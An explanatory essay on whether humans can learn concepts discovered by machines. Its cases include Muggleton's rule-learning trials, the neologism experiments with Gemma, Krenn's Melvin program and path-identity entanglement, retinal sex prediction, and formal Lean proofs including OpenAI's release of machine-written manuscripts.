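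The computer scientist Stephen Muggleton and his colleagues have compared how well people work out a rule from examples with how well they apply it once a program has found it. Their programs learn logical rules from examples. Given a family tree, a program can learn that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. In a trial published in 2018, people studied examples of a relation among invented chemicals that had the same logical form as "grandparent". They could not work out the relation from the examples, but they applied it correctly once they had the program's rule. The rule was hard for them to discover but easy to understand, much like the quantum, though on a far smaller scale.

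These programs sometimes invent an intermediate concept, such as "parent", to keep a rule short, and they label it with an arbitrary symbol. In another experiment in the same paper, how well people understood a rule depended on its complexity and on whether it contained one of these arbitrarily labelled concepts.

Muggleton's group reported in 2021 that explanations can also do harm. The researchers disguised noughts and crosses as a contest over islands so players would not recognize it. A program then learned rules for winning. Its explanation improved people's play when the win was two moves away. When the win was three moves away, people who received the explanation did worse than people who had worked things out for themselves.

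The researchers explain this with what they call a cognitive window. A rule helps only if it is simple enough for people to take in and applying it takes less mental effort than solving the problem without it. An explanation outside this window can use up attention that learners could have spent finding a method that suited them. The three-move rules were still short by ordinary standards, and a patient teacher with a diagram could surely explain them, so one failed lesson is not enough to conclude that a concept is unteachable.

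A later trial by the same group found that participants understood more when simpler concepts came first, and that some of them rediscovered a general strategy of dividing a problem into parts. A machine's finding that seems incomprehensible on its own may therefore become understandable when taught as the last of several lessons, as quantum theory would for Newton.

### New words for machine concepts

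Some researchers think the missing names are a large part of the problem. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people need new words for what machines represent, because people and machines group things differently. If researchers find a pattern that mostly tracks whether a text is positive or negative, they tend to call it "sentiment" and stop looking. A new word would remind them that the machine's version may differ from theirs. People can also combine short words, as in "houseboat", in ways they can't combine long descriptions.

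Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may already be able to describe anything, if necessary at length, but argue that conversation would suffer if people had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. That is a good reason to coin words, but it implies that people can communicate a concept without having a word for it. Hewitt and colleagues also describe AlphaZero's chess concepts as alien but learnable. A concept that grandmasters can learn would be unfamiliar rather than alien by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's stricter definition.

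A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers add one new word to the model's vocabulary, use it in prompts, and adjust only that word's numbers until the model responds in the desired way. Because nothing else in the model changes, it responds to prompts without the word exactly as before.

Two of their three small trials used new words to teach human concepts to Google's Gemma model. The first word made Gemma write answers of a requested length, which it never did on the test questions without the word. The second made its answers more varied. Without the second word, when Gemma had to guess a secret number from 1 to 9, it nearly always answered 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. Ten random guesses have a 69% chance. The second word raised Gemma's chances substantially.

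In the remaining trial, the researchers tried to bring a concept from the model to people. Gemma rated its own answers, and the researchers trained a word for the kind it rated highly. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good", Gemma wrote effusively, and when they asked for one that was extremely "not good", it refused to give a recipe. On average, it rated the first kind of answer 3.8 out of 5 and the second 3.2. People can learn from this that Gemma rates refusals lower, but they need no new concept to understand that.

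A later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), asked Gemma to explain its new words. The researchers trained seven words for simple types of answer, such as short, flattering or wrong ones. To check an explanation, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured how much of the gap between Gemma's usual style and the training examples it closed. The new words themselves closed 92% of the gap on average. Detailed descriptions, which another model compiled from Gemma's replies to a questionnaire, closed 83%, and Gemma's first suggestion for a synonym closed only 25%.

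Some of the synonyms made little sense to people. For a word that meant "in a single sentence", Gemma suggested "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's answers fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, had never been trained on the new word, but the same request cut its median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym.

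A person can learn in a few seconds that "lack" means "brief" to these models, and might even guess it, since a brief answer lacks detail. Models also have difficulty with new human words. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites research in which replacing one word of a sentence with a recent coinage of nearly the same meaning almost halved the quality of machine translation.

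Another experiment in the later paper comes closer to a concept that people lack. The researchers trained a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Shorter answers are sometimes more probable, but length is only one factor, and nobody can fully describe the others. Gemma produced such answers 28% of the time when given five examples in the prompt, and 67% of the time when given the trained word. Nobody tested whether people could learn the concept. Researchers could show volunteers thousands of pairs of answers, tell them each time which one Gemini assigned the higher probability, and see whether they improved on pairs they had not seen. If they did, researchers could then test whether the volunteers could teach others what they had noticed.

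### An idea from machine-designed optics experiments

In quantum physics, an idea did pass from a machine's output to one physicist and then to many. In the mid-2010s Mario Krenn, then a doctoral student in Vienna, wrote a program called Melvin to design experiments with light. His group had been unable to find arrangements that would produce particular entangled states, in which measurements on separate photons give related results. Melvin combined virtual lasers, crystals and mirrors largely at random, calculated the resulting quantum state, and reported the designs that produced the desired one. It also saved useful combinations as new building blocks.

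One design succeeded in a way that at first puzzled Krenn. When he worked through the calculation, he saw that the paths of photons from different crystals overlapped. In 2017 he and his colleagues published the general principle as entanglement by path identity.

A simple version uses three crystals in a row with one weak laser shining through them. Very occasionally, a crystal converts a laser photon into a pair of new photons. Each new photon has a kind of twist in its light wave, which can have the value 0, 1, 2 and so on, and always starts at 0. Between one crystal and the next, a device adds 1 to the value of every photon created in an earlier crystal. Photons from the first crystal pass through two devices and end at 2. Those from the second pass through one and end at 1, and those from the third pass through none and stay at 0.

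The physicists align the crystals so that pairs from all three leave along exactly the same paths. Nothing then records which crystal produced the pair, and the state combines all three possibilities:

(|0,0⟩ + |1,1⟩ + |2,2⟩) / √3

The numbers in each bracket are the values of the two photons. Each possibility has an amplitude of 1/√3 and therefore a probability of one third. Measuring one photon gives 0, 1 or 2 at random, and the other photon always gives the same value as the first. Ordinary pairs with matching values would show this agreement too, but here the three amplitudes can interfere in other measurements. If the paths did not coincide, someone could in principle find out which crystal had produced the pair, and the entanglement would disappear.

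Physicists understand this principle, since they can explain it in a few minutes and adapt it to other states without the program. A group in Vienna demonstrated a source of this kind in 2020.

Melvin had no such principle. It tried combinations of parts that Krenn had given it, and Krenn formed the concept when he asked why one combination worked. Physicists had already used overlapping paths in a 1991 interference experiment, though for a different purpose. King (2026) writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that getting machines to invent concepts beyond those their designers specified is still an unsolved problem. The case shows that people can find a new idea in a machine's results. It is weaker evidence that they can always do so, because a design that nobody managed to explain would not have led to a paper about a general principle.

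### A difference in the retina that nobody had noticed

Machines can also detect details that experts have looked at for years without noticing. In 2018 Google researchers trained a network on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, mainly to predict the risk of heart disease. The network could also tell whether a photograph came from a man or a woman. Given one of each, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors could not do this and had not known it was possible.

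Researchers at the University of British Columbia later tried to find out what such networks use to tell male retinas from female ones. In a 2023 study, they trained their own network and made images that highlighted the areas that most affected its decisions. They used these images to list 14 possible differences between male and female retinas. Nine of the 14 showed up in a second set of photographs, and five of those nine in a third. On average, men's retinas had longer blood vessels with more branches and branching points, and the vessels covered a larger share of one quadrant of the retina. The area around the optic nerve was also darker in men.

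The researchers then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the doctors did no better than chance or than people without medical training, and afterwards they did much better. The researchers could teach part of what the network had found because each difference involved something doctors already knew how to see, such as a vessel or a dark patch. Previously, the doctors had no reason to compare these features between men and women.

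The study did not show that the five differences account for everything the network uses. They are differences between averages, so many men and women will not fit them, and a doctor who relies on them will make mistakes that the network may avoid. The network might combine hundreds of weak signals, more than anyone could keep in mind at once. Researchers could test whether it uses more than the five differences by digitally editing them out of photographs and measuring how accurate the network remained. They could then look for more differences and teach them to doctors until the network's advantage disappeared or the doctors stopped improving.

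### Proofs that computers have checked and proofs that people understand

A computer can confirm that every step of a proof written in Lean is correct, but people understand the proof only if they see why the result holds. The history of the four-colour theorem shows that a proof can be correct or understood without being both. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that mathematicians accepted for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. They had understood Kempe's idea well, and it still proves that five colours are enough, but his argument for four was wrong. Appel and Haken's later proof was correct, though nobody can take it in as a whole, and in the early 2000s Georges Gonthier had a computer verify a version of it in full.

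A formal check also guarantees only the statement somebody typed in. When Lean subtracts one natural number from another, for example, it stops at zero, so 3 − 5 gives 0. Someone who forgets this could state that a certain difference is never negative and get a valid proof of something other than what they meant. People therefore have to read the formal statement carefully, even if they leave the proof to the machine.

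On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes announcement. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, one contains a result about where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function cannot lie, which bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Another contains a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that the results without them could contain errors.

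A day after the release, nobody outside OpenAI could have studied more than a few of these papers. A specialist who spent two weeks on each would need about 28 years of full-time reading to finish them all. Nine mathematicians helped to verify OpenAI's single result on unit distances in May. So it is far too early to say how many of the manuscripts are correct and important, or whether any contains an idea that people will struggle to understand.

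Formal proofs may help people understand results as well as trust them. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for help checking a theorem whose proof he found very hard to keep in his head. Volunteers translated the proof into Lean, and he said the work taught him what made it succeed. But Scholze already knew the ideas behind his theorem, and he could discuss each obstacle with the volunteers. Readers of a machine's proof may have to find its main idea themselves, as Krenn did with Melvin's design. They could also ask the model for a simpler version or the reason behind a step, and test its answers by trying to prove something new.
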